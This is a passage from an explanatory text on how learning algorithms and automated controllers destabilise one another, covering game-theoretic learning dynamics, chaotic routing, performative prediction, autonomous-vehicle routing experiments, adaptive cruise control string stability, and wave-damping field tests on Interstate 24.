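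For some purposes, the average is enough. Self-play is a leading way to compute strategies for large zero-sum games, and a programmer who wants one good strategy can discard the individual rounds and keep the average. An owner who cares only about long-run winnings also loses nothing, because all the paths that Sato and colleagues studied in the zero-sum game, including the chaotic ones, earn the equilibrium payoff on average. The results of single steps stray further from that average, though, so they noted that a cautious player would prefer the equilibrium. This reassurance applies only to zero-sum games. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes large groups with similar interests, where chaos leaves the learners worse off even on average.

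Average behavior is not enough for anyone affected by the play as it happens. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose average position is moderate while they swing between extremes. Theorists often say that such play "converges weakly" to equilibrium, which *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* compares to saying that the moon converges weakly to the earth.

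Averaging is also awkward for neural networks, because a network with the average of two sets of parameters need not behave like a random choice between them. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies a simplified model of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell the fake data from real data. Each player in the model controls the inputs to a non-linear function, and the payoffs depend only on the outputs. Gradient learning cycles in this model too. In some cases an average recovers the equilibrium, but the player has to keep many past sets of parameters and choose among them at random.

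Outside zero-sum games, vanishing regret ensures only that average joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single option. This is a weak guarantee. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point to a known example in which players at such an equilibrium use only options that are always worse than some alternative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy (2026)* proves that learning can be chaotic even while average joint play approaches a stricter type of equilibrium at the best possible rate. An engineer who sees low regret in a program's logs therefore cannot conclude that its behaviour has settled.

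### Taking turns, looking ahead and pulling back

The simplest remedy is to have the players take turns. The mismatcher moves first, and the matcher responds to the new x instead of the old one. In the xy game this conserves x² + y² − ηxy, so for any learning rate below 2 the players stop spiraling but still orbit the equilibrium on an ellipse. At a rate of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%, however long they play. Bailey and colleagues proved that a gradient learner that takes turns also has bounded total regret, whatever its opponent does. Taking turns is common when one programmer trains two networks, and competing firms may do it without planning to, by responding to each other's last move.

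To reach the equilibrium, the players can look ahead. In the *extragradient* method, both work out where an ordinary step would take them, find the slopes there, and then apply those slopes from where they started. In the xy game this gives

new x = (1 − η²)x − ηy

new y = (1 − η²)y + ηx

which is the ordinary step plus a small pull towards the equilibrium. The squared distance is now multiplied by (1 − η²)² + η², or 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any learning rate between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.1 the multiplier is 0.9901. After 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times nearer to the equilibrium, where the ordinary rule would have left them 145 times further away. *Optimistic* methods have a similar effect without the trial step. They assume that the latest change in payoffs will happen again, and so use twice the latest payoff minus the one before it.

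Both players have to look ahead for the pair to settle. If only the matcher does, and the mismatcher is an ordinary gradient learner, the matcher's trial step predicts the mismatcher's next position exactly, so the matcher responds to the new x. This is the same as the turn-taking rule, and the pair orbits without settling. A firm therefore cannot make the pair converge by improving only its own program.

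Regularisation can also provide this pull if the penalty stays equally strong throughout play. Each player subtracts from its payoff a penalty for moving away from a chosen point, such as a fair coin. Forgetting in Galla and Farmer's model has much the same effect. If the chosen point is zero and the penalty has strength a, the rule for x becomes new x = (1 − ηa)x − ηy, and likewise for y. With a = η = 0.1, the multiplier is again 0.9901. But the extragradient pull leads to the equilibrium wherever it is, while this one leads towards a point the programmer chose. If the equilibrium were at x = y = 1 and the penalty still pulled towards zero, the players would settle at about x = 1.09 and y = 0.89. A weaker penalty would reduce the error, but below a strength of about 0.05 the players would spiral outwards again.

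This bias matters in a method of training language models called Nash learning from human feedback. A population's preferences can be circular, with answer A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the method treats the choice of answers as a zero-sum game. Existing algorithms usually regularise. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that, without the penalty, optimistic multiplicative weights converges exponentially fast to the original equilibrium after an initial phase. They assume that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability.

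### How fast actual play converges

The xy game makes convergence look easier than it is, because the players' choices are unbounded. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) showed that optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow to converge, and attributed this to its failure to forget the past quickly. Optimistic gradient learning, by contrast, has a duality gap that shrinks at a rate of 1/√T or faster over T rounds.

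Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, attributed slow convergence to what happens near the edge of the strategy space. If the equilibrium gives some option a very small probability δ, the players spend many steps near this edge, where looking ahead removes hardly any of the quantity that ordinary learning would conserve. For zero-sum games with a single, interior equilibrium, they proved that convergence is exponential but its speed scales with e^(−1/δ), and that no analysis can improve on this dependence. Ignoring other constants, reducing δ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes convergence about 3,000 times slower. A guarantee of exponential convergence may therefore be of little use to an engineer whose equilibrium includes a rarely used option.

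In October 2026 most of the same team extended exponential convergence to games with many players. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) covers harmonic games, in which the amounts that players would gain or lose by changing their own choice, suitably weighted, sum to zero at any combination of choices. Two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are a special case. Optimistic and extragradient versions of follow the regularised leader converge exponentially fast in harmonic games, even those with several equilibria, if the learning rate is small and constant and the game meets a mild regularity condition. The ordinary versions move away from equilibrium exponentially fast in a subclass of these games built from two-player interactions.

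All of these guarantees assume that each player learns what every option would have earned on average against the opponent's current mix. A real seller usually sees only the profit from the price it charged. With only that information, actual play in zero-sum games cannot approach equilibrium faster than t^(−1/3) on average over t rounds, or t^(−1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability. At the t^(−1/4) rate, making the duality gap ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that players who can also see each other's choices, as firms can see competitors' prices, achieve t^(−1/2), so the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

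The difficulty is that players can measure their distance from equilibrium only by trying other options, some of them bad, while convergence of actual play requires them to play reasonably well in every round. The algorithm of Hait and colleagues estimates the whole game from past rounds, solves a regularised version of it, and keeps the resulting strategy for a period that doubles each time, so it changes strategy only about 20 times over a million rounds. Another approach uses the old result about averages. The players run a learner whose average converges, but in each round they play something close to its running average, so that the play itself converges. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems (2026)* adapts this approach to a wider class of games.

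According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics (2026)*, the best attainable speed of convergence is not fully understood even for two-player zero-sum games. The situation is worse for neural networks. Flokas and colleagues point out that the positive results for simple games do not carry over in general to complex ones. They also proved that gradient learning in their model can settle at points that are not solutions of the game, so two networks may stop changing without having reached a solution.

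## Many learners sharing roads or data

Learners can also destabilise one another when they want much the same thing. For example, nearly all commuters choosing between two roads gain when the traffic spreads out. Game theorists call this a *congestion game*, in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, servers or wireless networks, and each resource gets slower as more players use it.

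Routing games have a reputation for stability. Each has a *potential*, a single quantity that falls whenever a player switches to a faster option. Players who look after only themselves therefore all lower the same quantity, and many learning rules provably reach an equilibrium at its minimum if their steps are small enough. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied what happens when the number of players grows while each player's learning rate stays the same. The players' combined step grows with their number, and above a certain level of traffic it overshoots the equilibrium.

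### Two roads into a city

Suppose two roads lead from a suburb into a city, and the travel time on each is proportional to the number of cars on it. Let x be the share of drivers on road one, and let b be the share at which both roads take equally long. There are so many drivers that no single car makes a difference. Every morning each driver picks road one with probability x, and every night they all adjust that probability by multiplicative weights, the rule that the zero-sum players used. The next day's share is

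new x = x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(a(x − b)))

where a is the total traffic multiplied by a measure of the learning rate. Twice as many cars therefore have the same effect as learning that is twice as fast.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. If 60% of drivers use road one, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each night the drivers multiply the odds by e^(−a(x − b)), so the logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − b). Near the equilibrium, an error of d in the share corresponds to an error of d/(b(1 − b)) in the log odds, because the slope of ln(x/(1 − x)) is 1/(x(1 − x)). The night's adjustment subtracts ad from this, and converting back to shares gives

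new error = (1 − ab(1 − b)) × old error

Traffic settles if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, the same condition that applies to 1 − nk in the office with several cooling units. This means a must be below 2/(b(1 − b)). If the equilibrium puts 70% of the cars on road one, the limit is 2/0.21, or about 9.5.

With a = 8 the multiplier is −0.68. If 60% of drivers start on road one, the share on the following days is 77.0%, 65.7%, 73.0%, 68.0% and 71.4%, approaching the equilibrium of 70%. If traffic grows by 37.5%, a rises to 11 and the multiplier becomes −1.31. Even a start at 69%, close to the equilibrium, then leads to 71.3%, 68.3%, 72.2%, 67.1% and 73.8%. From about two weeks on, the share alternates between 50% and 90%. The swings grow because more drivers are reacting to the same jam, though no driver has become more impatient.

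### From a two-day cycle to chaos

As traffic grows further, the two-day cycle also becomes unstable. For b = 0.7, a four-day cycle replaces it at a ≈ 12.9. Cycles of eight and sixteen days follow, each over a narrower range than the last. In numerical experiments by Chotibut and colleagues, the ranges shrank by a factor that approached 4.669, the same constant as in the logistic map and many other routes to chaos.

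At a = 15, the traffic is chaotic. Two otherwise identical cities start with 60.0% and 60.1% of drivers on road one. Their shares stay within three percentage points of each other for ten days, but on day 18 the first city has 37% of its drivers on road one and the second has 66%.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that this model becomes chaotic whenever b is not exactly 0.5 and traffic is heavy enough. They showed that the map then has an orbit that repeats every three days, so the theorem of Li and Yorke applies, as it did to the autobidders. The theorem guarantees a large set of starting points whose paths repeatedly approach one another and separate again. Even so, at some levels of heavy traffic most paths end in a regular cycle, so a regular pattern in traffic records does not rule out chaos in this sense.

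When two roads are identical (b = 0.5), the limit is a = 8, lower than for any unequal pair, but beyond it the traffic only ever settles into a two-day cycle. At a = 11, one road's share of the traffic alternates between 10% and 90%, and with more traffic nearly everyone takes the same road one day and switches to the other the next. But with three or more roads, even identical ones, enough traffic leads to chaos.

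### Normal averages, longer journeys

In the earlier cycle between 50% and 90%, suppose that at this level of traffic road one takes 30x minutes and road two takes 70(1 − x). At equilibrium, both take 21 minutes. On a 50% day, road one takes 15 minutes and road two takes 35. On a 90% day, they take 27 and 7. Over the two days, each road averages 21 minutes and road one averages 70% of the cars, so a planner who saw only monthly averages would conclude that the roads were in equilibrium.

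Yet the average driver spends 25 minutes on the road every day. On a 50% day this is the mean of 15 and 35, and on a 90% day it is 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 7. The averages for the roads hide the loss because they give each day equal weight, while more drivers are on a road on the days when it is slow. In general, the average journey time divided by the best possible one is

1 + variance of x / (b(1 − b))

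which here is 1 + 0.04/0.21, or 1.19. The identical roads at a = 11 do worse, with journeys 64% longer than necessary, and the penalty approaches 100% as traffic grows.

The average share is correct because the log odds change each night in proportion to the error in the share and stay within bounds. An advertiser's bid multiplier responds to errors in spending in the same way, which is why the advertiser can meet its spending target on average while its bids swing.

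In zero-sum games, cycling players could still earn the equilibrium payoff on average, but here the learners do badly even on average. A driver who always took road one would average 21 minutes. The learners average 4 minutes a day more, and this gap, their regret, never fades. Equilibrium analysis would not reveal the problem. Its usual measure of waste, the *price of anarchy*, divides the total travel time at the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total travel time, and for these two roads it is exactly 1, the best possible value.

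### Cars that learn their routes

Simulations of individual cars are a useful check on models that treat drivers as a continuum with one shared probability, since real drivers are not like that. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers crossing Csömör, a small town in Hungary, within an hour. There were two starting points and two destinations, with three routes for each combination. For 1,000 simulated days, all the drivers were simulated people who kept a running estimate of each route's travel time and tended to choose the faster ones. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with autonomous cars that used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the Q-learner's table. Each car had its own network and learned only from its own trips. The cars trained for 3,000 days against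 human drivers whose habits stayed fixed, and then both groups learned together for another 2,000.

Cars rewarded only for their own speed cut their travel times by 4.57%, while the remaining human drivers' travel times rose by 0.70%. The cars crowded onto the best routes and pushed some drivers onto worse ones. Cars rewarded for delaying human drivers increased those drivers' travel times by 5.43% and their own by 36.29%. These figures are averages over three runs.

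When cars were rewarded for reducing everyone's travel time, including their own, the average journey in the town took about 7% longer than before. Human drivers saved 0.27%, but the cars' own journeys took 23.06% longer. The cars would have done better by repeating the choices of the people they had replaced, so this was a failure to learn. They probably failed because one car's choice of route barely changes an average over many vehicles, so the car gets almost no evidence about whether it chose well. The cars seem to have learned to predict the town's travel times without learning how to improve them. The error in their networks' predictions fell steadily, so the usual sign of trouble was absent.

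In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, largely the same team (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) reported clearer failures in a much smaller setting, with 22 cars and two routes. Cars on the short route must give way to cars on the longer one. The best outcome is for everyone to take the short route. Everyone taking the long route is also an equilibrium, because a lone car on the short route would have to wait for all the others.

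A single learning car among 21 people found the short route quickly with every algorithm tested. With ten learning cars, only IPPO and MAPPO, two multi-agent versions of proximal policy optimisation, found it within 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. Two of the algorithms that failed, including independent Q-learning, began to have problems with as few as four learning cars. As the number of learners rose, the proportion that chose correctly fell towards chance. When the simulated people also adapted, the whole group could shift from the good equilibrium to the bad one.

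This failure differs from the one on the two roads because no car overcorrects for a jam, and the best outcome has all the cars on one route. The algorithms probably fail because each car, by trying different routes, distorts the evidence the others learn from. A car that tries the long route delays those on the short one, so the short route looks worse than it would once every car had settled. The experiment shows only that the algorithms failed in the time allowed, with settings the team chose for a paper arguing for caution.

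Akman and colleagues compared the 377 selfish cars in Csömör with the earlier human drivers, not with a known optimum, so the cars could have counted as a success even if they fell well short of the best routes. This may explain why they appeared to succeed when ten cars failed on two routes.

Psarou and colleagues also doubt that simulators can solve the problem, because there is no accurate model of how people choose routes and respond to change. Training on real streets would subject other road users to the effects of the experiments. Central training can sometimes speed up learning, but travellers would have to share their destinations.

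### Predictions that change their own data

Learners can share data much as they share a road. When a traffic app forecasts a clear road, drivers take it, and the app's next training data show a jam. *Performative prediction*, a framework from Perdomo and colleagues, describes predictions that change the outcomes they predict. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

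Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, extended the framework to several models that predict the same thing. They suggest hedge funds as an example. The funds forecast a price from the same economic data and then trade on their forecasts, which moves the price. Fund i has an influence λᵢ, which might stand for its capital, and the outcome moves against the forecasts:

outcome = base value − (λ₁ × forecast 1 + … + λₙ × forecast n) + noise

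Each forecast is a weighted average of some indicators. After every round, each fund retrains with an algorithm related to multiplicative weights, which shifts weight towards the indicators that would have reduced the fund's squared error.

This system has exactly one stable point, which also minimises the funds' total error. Piliouras and Yu proved that, under mild conditions, the funds converge to it from any start that gives every indicator some weight, provided their learning rates, which may differ, are small enough. But if the funds all use the same learning rate, however small, the system becomes chaotic once their total influence L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is large enough.

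The proof uses the two-road model again. With two indicators and funds that start alike, the weight on the first indicator follows the same formula as the share of drivers on road one. In the simulated example, b is 0.7 and a is 20η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate. The 1 comes from the change in each fund's own forecast, and the L comes from the change that all the funds together cause in the outcome.

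With η = 0.05, a is 1 + L. Suppose each fund has an influence of 1. A fund that tested its model alone would find a = 2, far below the limit of 9.5. Eight funds together give a = 9 and still settle, but adding a ninth raises a to 10 and they no longer settle. With fourteen funds, a = 15, and Piliouras and Yu found chaos at that value in both the weights and the funds' errors. The weights stayed chaotic when the funds estimated their corrections from small samples of data.

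Only the total influence matters in this formula, so one fund with an influence of 14 would produce the same chaos as fourteen small ones. An investigator could not tell from the forecasts alone whether the market had too many models or one that was too powerful. It is uncertain how far this applies to real markets. The formula assumes that prices always move in the opposite direction to forecasts and in strict proportion to them, but traders who follow a forecast can also make it come true.

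### Relaxing the assumptions

The two-road result depends on drivers who "all act in unison", as Chotibut and colleagues put it. Suppose instead that half of them reconsider on even days and half on odd days, each responding only to the latest travel times. The group then corrects half as much of an error each night. When b = 0.7, this doubles the limit on a to about 19.

That gain disappears if drivers also respond to the day they skipped. Writing k for ab(1 − b), the rule near the equilibrium becomes

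new error = today's error − (k/2) × (today's error + yesterday's error)

and the errors shrink only if k is below 2, which is the original limit. Half of each correction now rests on old information, and this delay cancels the benefit of taking turns. The swing that appears at the limit lasts four days instead of two. Staggered updates therefore help only if they reduce how much the group learns per day. The learning cars offer a related warning. In both simulations they chose in order of departure, with information about the choices of cars ahead of them, and the ten cars on two routes mostly failed anyway.

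If traffic stays constant, a learning rate that shrinks over time eventually brings *a* below the limit. But if the rate falls as 1/√n by day n, traffic that grows as √n cancels the effect and can keep the system chaotic forever. This is far-fetched on a road, where traffic would have to grow tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000, but an online service can grow that fast. A stronger objection, from Chotibut and colleagues, is that *a* can take impractically long to fall below the limit even without growth. They cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 devices sharing three wireless networks failed to settle under standard learning rules and did worse than devices using a simple greedy rule. A driver whose learning rate is almost zero would also be slow to react to a closed bridge.

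*Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-road traffic game can still be chaotic when drivers adjust their learning rates in response to results. In its model, drivers take small steps when one road has clearly been better over time and larger ones when the two roads' records are similar, but the learning rate never falls to zero. This rule helps little because the differences between the roads cancel out over time as traffic swings, so their records come to look alike and the drivers raise their learning rate towards its maximum.

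Forgetting is a more promising remedy for instability than changing the learning rule. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that memory loss can prevent chaos, which fits Galla and Farmer's random games, where forgetting also had a damping effect. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) reports that the instability found with multiplicative weights also occurs under a wider class of rules in the same family.

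When drivers differ, so that driver i has a learning rate corresponding to aᵢ and chooses road one with probability xᵢ, the multiplier becomes 1 minus the average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over all drivers. Firm habits make this average smaller. If half the drivers take road one 95% of the time and the other half 45%, road one still carries 70% of the traffic, but the limit on a rises from 9.5 to 13.6. Unequal learning rates can make traffic less stable. Suppose every driver chooses road one 70% of the time, four-fifths of them have a = 4 and the rest have a = 40. The average a is 11.2, above the limit of 9.5, so the traffic does not settle, although it would if every driver had a = 4.

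Diversity therefore changes the limit but does not remove it. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* proves that if the two roads differ, fast enough learning makes even a mixed population chaotic. The population's average share on each road still converges to the equilibrium value, though a single driver's average may not. In the paper's numerical experiments, chaotic traffic sometimes delayed drivers less than a regular cycle did, so a planner who replaced the chaos with a regular cycle could make journeys longer.

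## Cruise control, learned driving and stop-and-go waves

Drivers on the same road affect one another because each has to match the speed of the car in front. On a busy motorway, traffic may slow to a crawl and then speed up again even when there is no accident or roadworks ahead. These stop-and-go waves travel backwards along the road as each driver brakes in response to the car ahead.

Adaptive cruise control automates this part of driving. A sensor measures the gap to the car ahead, and a program adjusts the car's speed to keep the gap the driver selected. The program follows a fixed rule, so it is an adaptive system but not a learning one. Engineers test for *string stability* to find out whether a line of such cars will produce waves. A line is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if the disturbance grows.

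### Ten per cent per car

Suppose a driver briefly slows by 2 mph, and every car behind slows by 10% more than the car ahead of it. The first follower slows by 2.2 mph, the second by 2.42 mph, and the twentieth by 2 × 1.1²⁰, or about 13.5 mph. If the traffic was moving at 60 mph, the 36th follower has to stop. If each car instead slowed by 10% less than the one ahead, the twentieth would slow by about 0.24 mph.

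A driver or controller that slows by 2.2 mph when the car in front slows by 2 is behaving normally, and each car in the line soon returns to its old speed. In the office with two cooling units, the error grew over time. Here the disturbance fades over time in each car but grows from each car to the one behind it, so someone who watches a single car sees nothing wrong.

A car amplifies a slowdown if it reacts too late or too gently. Suppose it follows one second behind its leader, and the leader slows by 6 mph, or 2.7 metres per second. A one-second gap is 2.7 metres shorter at the lower speed, so the follower can get that much closer while it reacts. If it gets any closer, it has to drive slower than the leader for a while to reopen the gap, and the next car then faces a bigger slowdown than the follower did.

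The amount of amplification depends on how quickly the leader's speed varies. If that speed rises and falls smoothly at some frequency ω, the follower's speed soon varies at the same frequency, but by a different amount and slightly later. The *transfer function* Γ describes both differences at every frequency. Its size is

|Γ(ω)| = variation in the follower's speed / variation in the leader's speed

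and a line of identical cars is string stable if |Γ(ω)| never exceeds 1 at any frequency. A real disturbance is a mixture of frequencies, and n cars multiply each part of the mixture by |Γ(ω)|ⁿ. A single frequency above 1 is therefore enough to produce a wave if the line is long.

### A jam without a bottleneck

Traffic jams can form without a bottleneck, such as a merging lane. Some traffic engineers used to argue that every jam starts at one, and that a "phantom" jam is one whose bottleneck nobody has found. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan tested this by putting 22 cars on a single-lane circuit with no bottleneck. The circuit was 230 metres long, which gave each car about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length. According to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, the drivers kept to a steady 30 km/h and traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a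 wave began to move backwards round the circuit. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. In *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) reported that the jam emerged roughly ten minutes after a uniform start.

The circuit turns the line of cars into a feedback loop, since a disturbance that passes through all 22 cars returns to the one that started it. If each car amplified the disturbance by 10%, it would return about 8 times as large (1.1²²). On an open road, it would not return to the driver who caused it. The experiment therefore shows that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but not that most motorway jams do.

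### Seven models of car

These drivers were human, and a program with a radar might be expected to do better. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove a set pattern of speeds, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, and the test car followed under cruise control at its shortest or longest gap setting. The researchers had no access to the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a simple rule to each car's behaviour:

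acceleration = k₁ × (gap − g₀ − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here g₀ is the gap the car keeps at a standstill, T is the time gap, which sets how much more distance the car keeps as it speeds up, and k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly it responds to errors in the gap and in speed. Measurements of the gap and the leader's speed reach the controller after a delay.

All seven models were string unstable at both settings. The rule itself shows why. Without the delay, its transfer function satisfies

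|Γ(ω)|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁T)²ω²)

This is at most 1 when the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. The denominator minus the numerator is ω² × (ω² + k₁(k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2)), which is never negative at any frequency only if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

The left-hand side is between about 0.3 and 0.9 for the fourteen fitted rules. A controller that keeps the same distance at every speed has T = 0, so it cannot meet the condition.

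One of the cars, a full-size sedan, had k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and T = 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting. To meet the condition with the same gains, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds, three times as long. It could also meet the condition at its shortest setting if k₂ rose to about 1.2. This car fails the condition because it corrects too little, unlike the cooling units in the office, which were unstable because together they corrected too much.

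Delay makes the condition harder to meet. The sedan's estimated delay of 0.95 seconds raises the fitted rule's maximum amplification of a disturbance from 13% to 28% per car. The 28% applies to speed variations that repeat about every 35 seconds, while those that repeat more often than about every 19 seconds shrink. A line of these sedans would therefore smooth out quick taps on the brake but amplify slower changes in speed. This dependence on frequency may explain an earlier result. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a luxury electric car's cruise control was string unstable, yet that moderately long lines of such cars could still damp some disturbances.

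Gunter and colleagues tested the prediction by having seven of the sedans follow a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed to 44 mph, and each car behind braked harder than the one before. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and its driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. In a simulation with the fitted rule, the last car stayed fast enough for its cruise control to remain on, so the two-car tests understated the problem.

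An engineer who tests one car on an empty road cannot find this fault, because the car has no leader to respond to. Two cars are enough to reveal it, but only if the engineer compares their speed swings as well as checking that the follower keeps a safe distance. The consequences also depend on how many cars are in the line. In simulations, lines of one mid-size SUV model failed once they had more than four cars, because a car either slowed too much for its cruise control to work or hit the one ahead. Lines of a hybrid hatchback worked with up to 15 cars, but lines longer than that failed for every model.

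These tests do not prove that cruise control makes traffic worse. Human drivers also amplify disturbances, and Gunter and colleagues cautioned that the commercial systems might amplify them less than people do. They left that comparison for later work. The cars they tested were from 2018, and newer models may behave differently.

### One car that absorbs the wave

If small amplifications multiply, a car that passes on very little of the disturbance can cancel the effect of many others. Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), using a 260-metre circuit with 21 or 22 cars, only one of which could control its own speed. They told the other drivers to close any gaps, so that nobody would smooth out the waves on purpose.

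In their first experiment, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. The researchers then switched on a controller that holds a target speed unless the gap ahead becomes too short. They changed the target several times before returning the car to its human driver. The results for all 21 cars were:

| Control of the one car | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) |
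|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, with wave | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 |
| Target of 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 |
| Target of 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 |
| Target of 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 |
| Target of 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 |
| Target of 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 |
| Human driver again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 |

The best target speed, 7.5 m/s, almost exactly matched the average speed of the traffic, so the car rarely had to slow down. Fuel use fell by 43%, and 14% more cars passed per hour. At 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the car ahead and had to brake, which brought the wave back. The wave also returned after the researchers switched the controller off.

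One car can have such a large effect because it can offset the amplification by all the others. If each of the other 20 cars amplifies a disturbance by 10%, they multiply it by 6.7 on every lap. The disturbance still shrinks from lap to lap if the controlled car passes on less than about 15% of the variation that reaches it. The car can do this by letting a gap open when the car ahead speeds up, then using that gap to avoid braking when the car ahead slows down.

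In another run, a trained person instead of a computer drove the car at a speed that the researchers read out, and the standard deviation of speed fell by half. In a third, the controller set its own target without an outside observer, by averaging the car's speed over the past 38 seconds, roughly one lap. The standard deviation fell by 55% and fuel use by 28%, but slightly fewer cars passed per hour than before. The researchers tested each method in only one run of seven to ten minutes, on a track where nobody could change lanes.

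### A hundred cars on a highway

In November 2022 a consortium of universities and carmakers called CIRCLES tried the idea in rush-hour traffic. It put 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 cameras tracked every vehicle along a four-mile stretch. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A central server estimated the traffic ahead and suggested a speed to each car, and a controller in the car combined that suggestion with its own sensor data. Delay was again a problem because the commercial traffic data were about three minutes old, so the server had to correct for their age and supplement them with reports that the test cars sent every second. The team also expected that 100 test cars circling on one route would themselves back up an exit ramp, so it split them between two routes.

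The team trained some of the controllers by reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the training in a one-lane simulator, where a lead car repeated speeds recorded on Interstate 24. The learner drove behind it, followed by 24 simulated human drivers, and was trained to reduce the energy those drivers used. The simulated drivers were string unstable, so waves grew unless the learner absorbed them. Lee and colleagues then compared 12 versions of the in-car controller in simulation, some learned and some designed by hand. They chose a learned one for the Nissans and Cadillacs, which made up nearly the whole fleet.

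Learning can therefore remove an oscillation as well as cause one. The learner in this simulator had an easier task than the cars that learned their routes, because the drivers behind it followed a fixed rule and its score depended on the 24 cars it affected most. Training with fixed-rule drivers gives no evidence about what happens when many learned controllers follow one another closely. The highway test did not answer that question either, because the researchers expected automated cars to make up only 1–3% of the traffic.

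Lee and colleagues did not expect so few cars to remove the waves completely, and the waves persisted. Their evidence that the cars helped comes from particular places and times. On 16 November, two cars with active controllers visibly weakened a wave. It grew again as it passed four cars whose controllers were off, then weakened when it reached several active ones. Later that morning, fuel use was high in an area where every test car's controller was off. The controllers were active 38% of the time that day and 78% the next, when no comparably large area of high fuel use appeared.

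This pattern is encouraging, but traffic differs from day to day, and drivers may have switched the controller off because the traffic around them was already bad. Lee and colleagues attributed the difference in use to drivers' growing comfort with the system and to more reliable communication, and they gave no overall figure for the fuel saved. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, reported that the learned controllers smoothed traffic flow both in simulation and on the road. Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, said that "these vehicles will not eliminate congestion" in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), but he expected a steadier ride and significantly lower fuel consumption.

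The clearest measurement comes from a single car in the fleet, whose controller the team had designed from a mathematical model of traffic. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that over 1.4 kilometres, the variance of speed was 50% lower behind the car than ahead of it. On the circuit, the best target speed had reduced the variance by 96%. The effect on the highway was strongest within 200 to 400 metres of the car, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind it. This is expected from string instability on an open road, because the human drivers behind the car start amplifying small disturbances again. A highway therefore needs smoothing cars at regular intervals, whereas one car on a circuit meets the same wave on every lap.

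*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes later work on the same highway, in which several learned programs controlled speed-limit signs. It uses the highway's cameras to assess how well the signs warn drivers. Signs can reach every driver without special equipment in the car, but they work only if drivers obey them.

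### Which car caused the jam?

Suppose an investigator has a complete record of the line in which each car amplifies a slowdown by 10%. The *trigger*, the event that started the failure, was the front driver slowing by 2 mph. But speeds always vary slightly, and in a long enough unstable line almost any variation can grow into a jam, so if that driver had not slowed, another soon would have.

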